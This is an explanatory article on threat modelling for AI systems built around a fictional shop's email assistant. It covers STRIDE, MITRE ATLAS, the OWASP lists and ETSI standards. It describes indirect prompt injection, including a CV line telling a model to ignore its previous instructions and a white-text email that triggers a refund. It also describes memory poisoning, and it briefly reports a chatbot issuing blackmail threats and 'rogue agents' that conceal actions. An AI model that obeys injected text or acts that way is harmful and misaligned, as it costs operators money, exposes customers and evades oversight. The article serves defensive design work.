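# Threat Modelling for Misuse and Unexpected Behaviour in AI Systems, and the Safe Handling of Their Outputs

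## What threat modelling asks about an AI system

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what could go wrong with a system, how bad it would be and what to do about it. It comes from software security, where teams use it to find design flaws while they are still easy to fix. Teams now also use it for systems built around an AI model, where harm can come from an attacker, a user with bad aims, or unexpected model output.

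An imaginary shop has an AI assistant that handles 50,000 customer emails a day. The assistant writes database queries to look up orders, drafts replies that staff read on a web page, and can issue refunds of up to £50. These functions put customers' records, the accuracy of what staff tell people, and the shop's money at risk. A threat model of the assistant describes how each loss could happen and records a decision on it.

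### The four questions

Much current practice organises the work around four questions. The security consultant Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words them like this:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack's earlier version, which appears in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, the introduction to his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, opened with "What are you building?" He replaced "building" with "working on" because "building" implies that a team must analyse the whole product, including parts that it finished long ago and can now change only at great expense. "Working on" focuses the team on what is still changing. If the shop's developers are adding the refund function this month, they start with that function, the messages that can trigger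 it and the account it pays from.

This narrow focus can miss threats that appear only when parts combine. Shostack concedes that some practitioners deeply fear missing them, but he answers that the wider the view, the less of the analysis anyone can act on. That is a reasonable trade-off for ordinary software, but it looks weaker for the shop, where reading an email and issuing a refund are each harmless alone but become risky when reading an email can trigger a refund.

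"What can go wrong?" deliberately avoids the word "threat", which helps teams avoid arguing about terminology and lets people without security training answer. "What are we going to do about it?" allows four kinds of response. The shop could reduce the refund risk with a lower limit, eliminate it by removing the function, transfer it to an insurer, or accept it and write off small losses. The last question began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. It later expanded to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, asks instead whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack finds that version useful for beginners but harder to judge over the long run.

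The method behind the questions was developed at Microsoft. In an internal memo, *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) told product teams to look for six kinds of threat at the design stage: spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiability (a user can deny an action and nobody can prove otherwise), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. These are still known by their initials, STRIDE. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes the memo as the company's first documented method and sets out the four-step process that grew from it, in which engineers drew a diagram of the system, listed threats against each element, chose mitigations and validated the result. Other versions had nine or eleven steps, which was a lot to ask of engineers when most, he estimated, had received at most two hours of training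 in the previous few years. He claimed that his version was useful, not that it was the correct one.

### Models, agents and tool calls

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. It produces its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, by predicting a likely next token from the text so far, which is called the prompt. A model on its own is rarely the finished product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, content processing and web access. The shop's assistant is also a system. If the shop rents its model from another company, nearly everything the shop can change is outside the model.

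An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the agent interprets instructions, keeps a record of its state, observes its surroundings, selects an action and uses the outcome to help choose the next one.

A tool call is the model's request that other software perform an action. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, writes it as a pair: the name of a function and the arguments that go with it. A refund call in the shop would consist of the name "issue refund" and two arguments, an order number and an amount. In simplified notation the agent's choice at each turn is

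T = A(I, U, H, C)

where T is the tool call (or nothing, if the agent calls no tool), I the developer's standing instructions, U the user's request, H the history of earlier calls and their results, and C any outside material that the system has fetched, such as a web page or an email. In the shop, staff write U and strangers write C. Both feed the same function A, so a stranger's words can change what T turns out to be. The model itself moves no money, however. It emits text in an agreed format, and ordinary software reads that text and pays.

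Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, exploits the influence of C on T. An attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system because the recruiter's own software passes the line to the model. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

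### Three sources of harm

Security teams are most familiar with attackers who subvert the system. For example, someone sends the shop a complaint about a late parcel containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to refund £50. The model generates the refund call and the payment software executes it.

A user can misuse the system without subverting it. For example, an employee with a valid login might ask the drafting function for a convincing delivery notice, then send it to strangers to steal their card details. The assistant has done what its designers built it to do, which is to write good customer emails. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a digest of the report by Bengio and colleagues, lists scams, fraud and blackmail first among malicious uses. Users can also do harm by accident, for instance by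 sending drafts unread because the drafts are usually right.

A model can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it. Bengio and colleagues recall an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threats. One user reported the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", which no one had intended the chatbot to produce. The shop's assistant might fail less dramatically, by refunding the wrong order when a polite customer mentions two in one email.

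A £50 refund that the shop did not owe could come from any of these sources, and its accounts would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A filter that looks for hostile instructions will find none in the polite email about two orders. Closing the dishonest employee's account will not stop strangers who use white text. The £50 limit caps the loss on each refund whatever the cause.

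Some cases fit more than one category. If a customer falsely tells an AI customer service system that a parcel never arrived, a team could classify the fraud as an attack or as misuse. The choice matters little as long as the team includes the case on its list.

### Why methods for predictable software fit badly

Threat modelling developed around the assumption that software does the same thing every time. Microsoft's current guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, identifies several ways AI systems break that assumption.

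The same input can give different outputs, so a tester who sends the assistant one awkward email and sees a correct refund can't assume the next run will also be correct. At 50,000 emails a day, an error that occurs in one run out of ten thousand would occur about five times a day, and a short test would probably miss it. The team therefore has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes, rather than trace a single path through the code as it once did. Microsoft adds that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects. A shop that receives complaints in Polish but tests only in English hasn't tested how its assistant handles those complaints.

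Instructions and data also share one input stream. In SQL, the language of most database queries, a developer can send the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database engine never runs the text as a command. A language model instead receives the shop's standing instructions, the staff member's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which is why David C doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection. Analysts cannot rely on the model to separate instructions from data, so they have to enforce that separation outside the model. Training adds to the difficulty because developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant, which can lead them to follow instructions in a stranger's email too.

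Finally, tools turn text into action. A wrong refund call costs money at once, whereas a wrong sentence in a draft does no harm until somebody sends it or relies on it. *Agents of Chaos* catalogues attacks in which model output becomes a command, a file edit, a software installation or a request to an outside service. For a system that calls tools, David C equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Memory can also delay an attack's effect. If the assistant keeps notes on each customer, a malicious line stored in March can influence a refund in June.

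Microsoft overstates one part of the contrast when it writes that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely, whereas AI threat modelling aims to limit the damage. At Microsoft itself, Kohnfelder and Garg judged in 1999 that teams could in many cases reasonably leave denial-of-service threats unaddressed, provided they identified the threats and gave their reasons. Shostack's 2008 process listed accepting a risk among the standard responses. AI systems leave more residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, and leave it in the component that does the central work. The four questions still apply well enough to AI systems, but teams can no longer trust a test because it passed once.

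### What official guidance asks for

In November 2023 the NCSC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from sixteen other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Under the guidelines, providers of AI systems should assess the effects on the system, its users, organisations and wider society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", and document their decisions. The assessment therefore covers both attacks and unprovoked failures, including possible harm to people who never use the system.

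The agencies also ask providers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, with non-AI fail-safes where necessary. For the shop, this means the payment software should enforce the £50 limit, since telling the model in the prompt to respect it would not be enough. The advice also includes guardrails around model outputs and least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. However, NCSC and CISA place safety and fairness tests outside the scope of their advice, so providers are told to consider unexpected behaviour but get little help in finding it before release.

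The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on these guidelines. The government intended it as the basis for an international standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

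Organisations that follow the ETSI standard must design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. They must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. They must also analyse threats, and revisit that analysis whenever a new or changed setting brings security risks, at any stage of the system's life. If a developer finds a security threat it cannot resolve, it must tell the operator, who must tell the users. ETSI accepts that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after these measures.

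The same standard's definition of threat modelling is much narrower. Using wording from the UK code, ETSI defines it as a process to identify and address "potential security threats to a system" during design and development. The three threats it names for the exercise all require an attacker: data poisoning (planting malicious material in training data), model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data).

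Suppose a customer asks the shop whether a cake contains nuts. The assistant drafts a confident "no" based on the record for a similar cake, and a busy member of staff sends it. The customer may end up in hospital, even though nobody attacked the system, no data leaked and every permission was in order. A team that took ETSI's definition literally would have no reason to list this case. It might also overlook the employee with the fake delivery notices, who breached no security control, although ETSI does recommend telling users which uses the operator prohibits.

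ETSI's definition of threat modelling is narrower than the design duty in the same standard, which covers unexpected inputs and system failure. These can occur without an attacker, and a team will struggle to design for failures it never listed. ETSI could fairly reply that it wrote a cybersecurity standard and that the shop should have other procedures for food safety, but its design duty is not limited to attacks. The definition also stops at the end of development, while the standard's provisions call for more threat modelling whenever a relevant setting changes.

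Kohnfelder and Garg, who founded the method, defined a threat as "any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise" with an undesirable effect on system resources. This includes accidents, so the narrow reading did not come from them. But the resources they had in mind were files and registry keys, so their definition would still have left out the customer with the allergy. Bengio and colleagues use a broader definition, in which threat modelling anticipates how an AI system could be "exploited, misused, or otherwise cause harm". Under that definition, the answer about the cake and the white text in the complaint belong on the same list, and the same people have to decide what to do about both.

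## Mapping the system and the people it can harm

Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", needs an answer that the whole team can examine and debate. This is usually a map of what the system could damage, how data moves through it and whom its outputs reach.

### What the shop has to protect

Microsoft tells teams to identify assets, meaning anything worth protecting, before they think about attacks. The shop's obvious assets include customers' names and addresses, the account that pays refunds, and the logins that let the assistant reach other software. The standing instructions are an asset too, because anyone who can edit them can change every reply.

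Microsoft's list also includes users' safety, users' trust and the correctness of an agent's actions. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. In the shop, safety means that nobody has an allergic reaction because of a wrong reply, and correctness means that each refund goes to the right order for the right amount. Trust is harder to define, because staff can trust the drafts too much and stop checking them, or trust them too little and rewrite good replies, in which case the assistant saves no time. The asset to protect is therefore justified trust, and a rise in staff confidence is not necessarily an improvement.

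Listing assets also prompts a team to decide what the system must never do. The shop might forbid the assistant to tell a customer that a food is free of an allergen, or to reveal one customer's address to another. ETSI requires organisations to keep an inventory that records their assets and how those assets depend on each other. For instance, the refund account depends on the order database because a wrong price in the database can produce a wrong refund.

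### Drawing the diagram

A data-flow diagram shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. Every style of the diagram shares those four elements, according to *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper on threat modelling for applications built on language models. In the shop, the outside parties are the customers, the staff and the company that rents out the model. The processes are mail intake, prompt assembly (the program that builds each prompt), the staff web page and the refund tool. The data stores are the order database, the logs and the assistant's memory, which holds notes on each customer.

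The model is harder to place on the diagram. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, drew theirs as a process because they assumed it ran on the healthcare provider's own infrastructure. If the system had reached the model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an outside party and worried mainly about impersonation and missing records. The shop rents its model, so this convention makes it an outside party. That correctly shows that the shop doesn't control the model, but those two threats don't adequately cover what can go wrong when a model follows a stranger's instructions. The shop should therefore draw the model as an outside party and still question everything it returns.

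A teaching exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has students number every element of a system diagram and draw a separate trust boundary between the agent and each tool it calls. A trust boundary marks where data or requests pass between parts with different levels of trust or privilege. The shop numbers the arrows in its diagram so that entries in a later list of threats can refer to them.

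| No. | From and to | What moves | Trust boundary | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone with an email address → mail intake | Message and attachments | Public | Queue it for the assistant |
| 2 | Developers → prompt assembly | Standing instructions | None | Put them in every prompt |
| 3 | Staff → prompt assembly | Requests, such as "offer a replacement" | Prompt | Add them to the prompt |
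| 4 | Mail intake → prompt assembly | Text of the email | Prompt | Place it beside the shop's instructions |
| 5 | Memory → prompt assembly | Notes on the customer | Memory and prompt | Add them to the prompt |
| 6 | Prompt assembly → model | Finished prompt | Model company | Generate text from it, and keep a copy if the contract allows |
| 7 | Model → order database | Query | Database | Do anything that the assistant's login permits |
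| 8 | Order database → prompt assembly | Order records | Database and prompt | Add them to the prompt |
| 9 | Model → staff web page | Draft reply | Staff page | The browser displays it and may run code in it; a person can send it |
| 10 | Staff → customer | Reply | Public | Rely on it |
| 11 | Model → refund tool | Order number and amount | Refund | Pay up to £50 without asking anyone |
| 12 | Refund tool → customer | Money | Public | Keep it |
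| 13 | Model → memory | New note | Memory | Feed it into later prompts about that customer |
| 14 | Prompt assembly, model and refund tool → logs | Copies of prompts, outputs and tool calls | Logs | Engineers can read customers' details |

The arrows that start at the model leave out one step, since the shop's own software carries the model's text to each receiver.

Microsoft wants the map to show how the system actually operates, including where a person must approve something and how the system enforces that. The shop might state in its design document that staff check every draft. But if 30 people each work an eight-hour shift to check 50,000 drafts a day, they have about 17 seconds per draft. Arrow 10 should then have a note that the check is brief.

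The map should also include functions that the shop never meant to use. The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, whose examples include a small retailer's chatbot. If a model can read images but a team uses it only for language, Sotiropoulos advises the team to still consider what someone could do by sending it images. Customers send the shop photographs of broken mugs. If mail intake forwards them, words in a photograph can reach the model along arrow 4.

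### Why prompt assembly is a boundary

Microsoft calls prompt assembly a "first-class security boundary" because assumptions about trust accumulate there as software fetches, rewrites, stores and reuses text. A conventional diagram would not show a boundary there, because prompt assembly is a short program that joins pieces of text on one of the shop's own servers, without changing login or crossing a network.

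The pieces of the prompt have different authors. Developers wrote the standing instructions, a member of staff wrote the request and a stranger wrote the email. The order record comes from the shop's own database but may include a delivery note that the customer typed. The model wrote the notes in memory, some of which summarise strangers' emails. Prompt assembly merges all of these into one text, so a line with no authority can end up triggering a refund.

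*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) explains why older diagrams miss this. Analysts of ordinary software distinguish data flow, the movement of information, from control flow, the instructions a program carries out. For an agent the two are inseparable, so the paper treats them as one "task flow". In the shop's diagram, arrow 4 delivers data and may also carry commands, so the team should label it with both.

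Other researchers place boundaries at similar points. *Agents of Chaos* puts one wherever content (such as an email), authority (a refund call) or state (a stored note) moves between parties with different trust assumptions or privileges. *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026) finds that trust shifts whenever an agent interprets untrusted content, writes it into memory or turns it into a tool call. By that account, one email to the shop can cross three boundaries within the assistant's own software.

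### Following each output to its consumer

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, describes an "execution boundary" between generating language and acting in the real world. The shop's assistant crosses this boundary in several places, and the consequences depend on what receives the text. The same sentence may be harmless in a log and misleading in a draft, but cost the shop money if the refund tool can interpret it as a payment instruction. Each output therefore needs its own arrow on the map to whatever receives it, with a note of what that recipient can do.

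The note should describe everything the consumer can do, which is often more than the designers intended. The assistant only needs to look up orders, but if its database login can also delete them, orders can be deleted through arrow 7. The refund tool caps each payment at £50, but nothing in the diagram limits the number of payments, and 50,000 refunds at the cap would total £2.5 million. Sotiropoulos suggests listing every integration with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with that access. He also has teams ask what would happen if the assistant used its integrations in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose.

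A system diagram that ends at the model doesn't show how user input can pass through it to other components. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a code scanner called TITO that had a similar gap. TITO could flag a database query as vulnerable, but it missed where the query's contents came from. User input had crossed three trust boundaries without any checks between them, then reached the query through a model's tool call. A reviewer who saw only the query would probably fix that one line and leave unchecked input able to reach the next tool.

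### How researchers have drawn such maps

Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram of a healthcare assistant is one of the most detailed published examples. Patients and doctors type questions into a web application. An orchestrator plans the work, fetches patient records, consults outside services such as a translator and a medical knowledge base, and sends prompts to the model. The diagram has five outside entities, seven processes, four data stores and thirty-three data flows.

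Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight trust boundaries, which separate the users, the patient-record platform, the outside services, the orchestrator, exchanges with the model, the repository that supplies new model versions, the software that manages those versions, and the logs. For each boundary, they recorded the parts inside it, the assumptions between those parts, and the flows that cross it. They adapted the design from an open-source system that treated the patient-record platform as external, but moved the platform inside their system to protect the records better.

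Their rule was to suspect every flow that crossed a boundary. A follow-up, Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), kept the eight boundaries and assumed that flows inside each one were secure. This assumption makes thirty-three flows manageable, but it suits prompt assembly badly because the part of the orchestrator that fetches outside text and the part that prepares prompts sit inside the same boundary. A hidden instruction in the knowledge base would cross a boundary on its way in, then reach the prompt through flows that the analysts trust. It would cross another boundary on its way to the model, but by then it would be part of a finished prompt with nothing to show where it came from.

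The 2025 study also excluded overreliance, when people accept wrong output, by assuming that the model's outputs were trustworthy. That was a reasonable limit for a study of attacks, but a hospital that copied the map would need to add the doctor who acts on a wrong dose suggested by the model.

The diagram helpfully showed prompt injection in two places, the flow from the user to the web application and the model itself. Security staff could filter the flow while data scientists worked on the model, and Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that these teams often work separately. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi used the same boundaries to look for points that many attack routes share, such as tool connections, where one defence can interrupt several attacks.

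There is no agreed number of boundaries. The survey of penetration-testing agents uses three, and *Agents of Chaos* lists seven. *Every Component Passed Review*, a set of slides from the TROOPERS security conference, divides an agent into five zones and gives each a level of trust. Instructions found in the prompt get no trust, and memory is rated "uncertain". A team can use any of these schemes, as long as it has a reason for putting parts with different authors or different powers inside the same boundary.

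### Whom the assistant can harm

A team looks for attacks by following the arrows on the system map inward from untrusted outsiders to assets, and looks for people at risk by following the arrows outward from the model until each reaches a person. The outward search works whether the harm begins with an attacker, a user or an ordinary mistake.

The operator, here the shop, loses money when a misleading email passes through prompt assembly and the model emits a refund call (arrows 4, 6 and 11). A single rude reply from the model can also damage the shop's reputation if a customer posts it online.

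Staff see the output on their web page. An employee who sends a wrong reply after checking it for 17 seconds may take the blame, even though the shop set that pace. If the browser runs code contained in a draft, that code may be able to act under the employee's login.

Customers receive what staff send. The customer with the nut allergy is harmed through arrows 9 and 10. Another customer may receive a stranger's address in a reply because the model's query returned two orders and the model mixed them up in its draft.

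Some of the people at risk have never dealt with the shop. Suppose a woman's former partner emails the shop, poses as the friend who sent her a present and asks where it went. The assistant looks up the order and drafts a reply containing her new address, and a member of staff sends it. She is one of the "affected data subjects" that *Agents of Chaos* includes among the stakeholders, and a list based on users would leave her out.

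Harm to society is harder to trace because each output can look fine on its own. If the model handles complaints in Polish less well than those in English, Polish speakers will get fewer of the refunds they are owed, even if every draft looks plausible. The harm again follows arrows 9 and 10, but it is visible only across thousands of replies. One shop's share of the harm may be small, but many shops may rent the same model and repeat the pattern.

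ETSI calls people outside the system "affected entities", but defines them as those "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes the woman whose address leaked, because the reply affects her directly. The wording looks like a drafting mistake, and a team would do better to include anyone an output can reach.

### Who answers for which part

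ETSI divides responsibility by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy and maintain it. Data custodians control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. One organisation can hold several roles. The company that trained the shop's model is a developer. The shop is a system operator and the custodian of its order data. It is also a developer of the system around the model, because it wrote the standing instructions and connected the refund tool.

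The shop cannot retrain the model, as the model company can, but it can reduce the database login's permissions or remove the refund tool. The model company may not know that the login or the tool exists. Software suppliers in between divide responsibility in a similar way. Microsoft tells developers who use its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, that they remain responsible for validating inputs, securing data flows and configuring tools. Writing an owner beside every element and arrow helps expose the ones that nobody has claimed. In its security guidance, Microsoft reports, without giving figures, that many teams see AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries. An arrow without an owner is a likely place for such a gap.

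ETSI provision 5.1.3-2 connects the roles through a duty to pass unresolved security threats down the chain. Operators receive the warning "so they can threat model their systems", and it should describe the risk in detail, its possible impact and what the recipient can do about it. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a document-summarising chatbot that may be open to indirect prompt injection. Operators who know this can add checks on incoming PDFs. In the shop, the model company would warn that its model sometimes follows instructions found in emails. The shop would add that threat to arrow 4 and tell staff to be suspicious of a draft that offers money nobody asked for.

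The duty runs only downstream, so the provision does not require a shop to tell the model company about a new trick it discovers, although ETSI separately requires both to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The duty also covers only security threats, so it may not apply to a known tendency to invent ingredients. Other provisions partly fill that gap, since developers should document likely failure modes and operators must explain limitations to users, but no one warns the woman whose address was leaked.

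Operators should also obtain assurance that outside companies can handle the risks assigned to them. Nagaraja and Bahsi left the poisoning of training data out of their analysis, reasoning that the contract with the model's supplier would cover it. A contract can settle who pays, but a poisoned model would still give patients bad advice, so the threat belongs on the operator's map even if someone else is responsible for preventing it.

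### When the map goes out of date

Some changes to a system call for a new look at threats even though the diagram stays the same. Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the standing instructions telling the assistant to consider a customer's history when deciding on refunds. The assistant's memory now influences payments, so a note saved from an old email could affect a refund. ETSI recommends that developers keep a log of changes to prompts and configuration, and Sotiropoulos suggests storing prompts in a version-control system, as programmers do with code.

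A new model can also change the system without altering the diagram. It may read images that the old one ignored, or follow instructions in emails more readily. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and operators must tell end-users before updating. A shop that rents its model depends on the supplier for notice, so ETSI also suggests that suppliers offer early access to new models, and versioned interfaces that let the shop stay on the old model while it tests the new one.

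Each new tool adds at least one arrow to the map. If the shop lets the assistant change delivery addresses, a stranger's email could redirect somebody else's parcel to the stranger's address, and the £50 limit would not prevent this. The shop should redraw the map before it switches the tool on. The new map should list the model version, prompt version and permissions it describes, so that later readers can check whether it still matches the system.

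## Listing attacks with threat catalogues

A map of the shop's assistant shows where harm could enter and whom it could reach, but not what to look for at each arrow. Threat catalogues, which are ready-made lists of attacks, weaknesses or kinds of damage, help with that. A team checks each entry against its own map.

### STRIDE's six categories

STRIDE, which began with Kohnfelder and Garg's memo at Microsoft, sorts threats by the kind of damage they do. A team goes through its diagram and asks whether each kind could occur at each point. The shop's answers might include these:

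| Category | Meaning | Place in the shop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as someone else | Mail intake (arrow 1) | A woman's former partner writes as the friend who sent her a present |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Order database (arrow 7) | A misleading email gets the assistant to raise the price recorded for an order |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | Logs (arrow 14) | An employee arranges a refund for a friend, and the logs don't show who asked for it |
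| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who should not have it | Reply to customer (arrow 10) | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | The system becomes too busy or too expensive to use | Model (arrow 6) | Someone sends 200,000 long emails overnight and uses up the shop's monthly budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains a power that nobody gave them | Refund tool (arrow 11) | A stranger's white text makes the assistant pay a refund |

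With fourteen arrows and six categories, the shop has 84 questions to ask, and it can dismiss many of them in seconds.

The categories remain useful as attacks change because they describe damage rather than technique. Although Kohnfelder and Garg wrote decades before anyone spoke of prompt injection, "elevation of privilege" accurately describes the white-text refund. But the category doesn't explain how the attack works, so a developer who doesn't know that a model can follow instructions in an email may look at arrow 11, see that only the assistant can call the refund tool, and move on.

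STRIDE also has no obvious place for the wrong answer that harmed the customer with the nut allergy.

### Attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against AI systems or that researchers have demonstrated. It groups the techniques by what the attacker wants at each stage, such as learning about the target, gaining access to it or stealing data.

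An attacker might first send the shop a few ordinary complaints to find out whether software answers them and how quickly refunds arrive. The attacker would then send an email containing the white text, followed by the same email from many addresses. Using STRIDE, the shop would probably record only one threat, elevation of privilege at arrow 11. A team using ATLAS would also look at the earlier steps, and might notice a run of near-identical complaints before the shop had paid anyone.

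An entry in ATLAS shows that an attack is possible but gives little indication of how common it is. The catalogue also doesn't explain how to assess a particular system. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) give this gap as a reason for proposing their own method.

### The two OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes short ranked lists of security risks for developers. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in August. It lists the same ten risks as the 2025 edition, but most have changed rank, one has been renamed, and some have wider definitions.

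| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | How it could appear in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | White text in a complaint triggers a refund |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A draft includes another customer's order |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant only needs to look up orders, but its login can delete them |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A software package that connects the shop to the model contains malicious code |
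| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants misleading text in the model's training data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One email sets off hundreds of paid calls to the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A draft says that a cake contains no nuts |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | A customer gets the assistant to reveal its refund rules |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search for similar past emails returns a stranger's messages |
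| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A draft contains code that runs in an employee's browser |

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks. The embeddings in the ninth entry are lists of numbers that let software find texts with similar meanings.

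These entries are more specific than STRIDE's. Under prompt injection, the 2026 list covers attacks in which someone plants text in "a low-privilege but trusted channel", such as a support ticket, to make a model use powers that the attacker lacks. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column on the new edition by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes the passage. The passage describes the shop's arrows 4 and 11 almost exactly, and would have helped the developer who moved on too soon.

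The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out in December 2025. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the older list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory and affecting other systems. The shop needs both lists because its assistant drafts replies as a component of an application and also acts on other systems when it pays refunds.

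*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists the ten risks: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Memory poisoning covers the malicious note that the shop's assistant stores in March and acts on in June. Exploitation of human trust covers a polished explanation that persuades a busy employee to approve a bad refund. Rogue agents are those that show misalignment, concealment or self-directed action, so this risk can arise without an attacker.

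Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that none of this is theoretical, but they name a specific incident for only six of the ten. They describe communication between agents, cascading failures, identity abuse and exploitation of trust only in general terms. Those four may be just as real, but the post gives less evidence for them.

### What a rank can show

Earlier editions of the language model list relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The expert vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders kept the incidents' share small so that one unusual year of data could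 not overturn the judgement of hundreds of people.

OWASP confirms in its announcement that it tested the vote against thousands of incidents. The announcement also quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, as saying that excessive agency is "now number three". The announcement gives neither the weights nor the full order. Invicti reports both and quotes the list at length. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, gives the same weights, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same order.

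A high rank mostly shows that many practitioners worry about a risk, which may not match the recorded harm. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because a rare threat would also leave few records.

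Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident data. Because that data had only a quarter of the weight, misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh. Invicti calls that move "probably still conservative", and for the shop it almost certainly is, since a wrong answer about nuts could do more damage than any £50 refund.

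The incident data also have gaps. If the shop refunds the wrong customer, it will correct its accounts and tell nobody, so no public database will record the mistake. The data therefore over-represent flaws in widely used products and failures dramatic enough for someone to report.

A threat can also fall in rank and still be serious. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that it dropped "because everything above it got more urgent", not because it became safe. The shop puts model output into a database query and a web page, so improper output handling may belong near the top of its own list.

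Eric (2026) argues in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Taiwanese series on AI security, that teams shouldn't treat the ranking as the order in which to fix the risks. A diagram he cites from the 2026 document sorts the ten risks into entry points, amplifiers and final impacts. Excessive agency and improper output handling are both amplifiers. They can make a successful injection trigger a payment or a leak when it would otherwise only have produced a strange sentence. On this view, a team should first decide which impact it can least tolerate and then work back from there. That suits the shop better than starting at number one, because the shop can't fix prompt injection but can change what the refund tool accepts.

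Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the new third place. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, and that restricting it will leave organizations less secure. That might be true of an agent that maintains software, but the shop's assistant can answer emails without permission to delete orders.

### Three methods on one company's system

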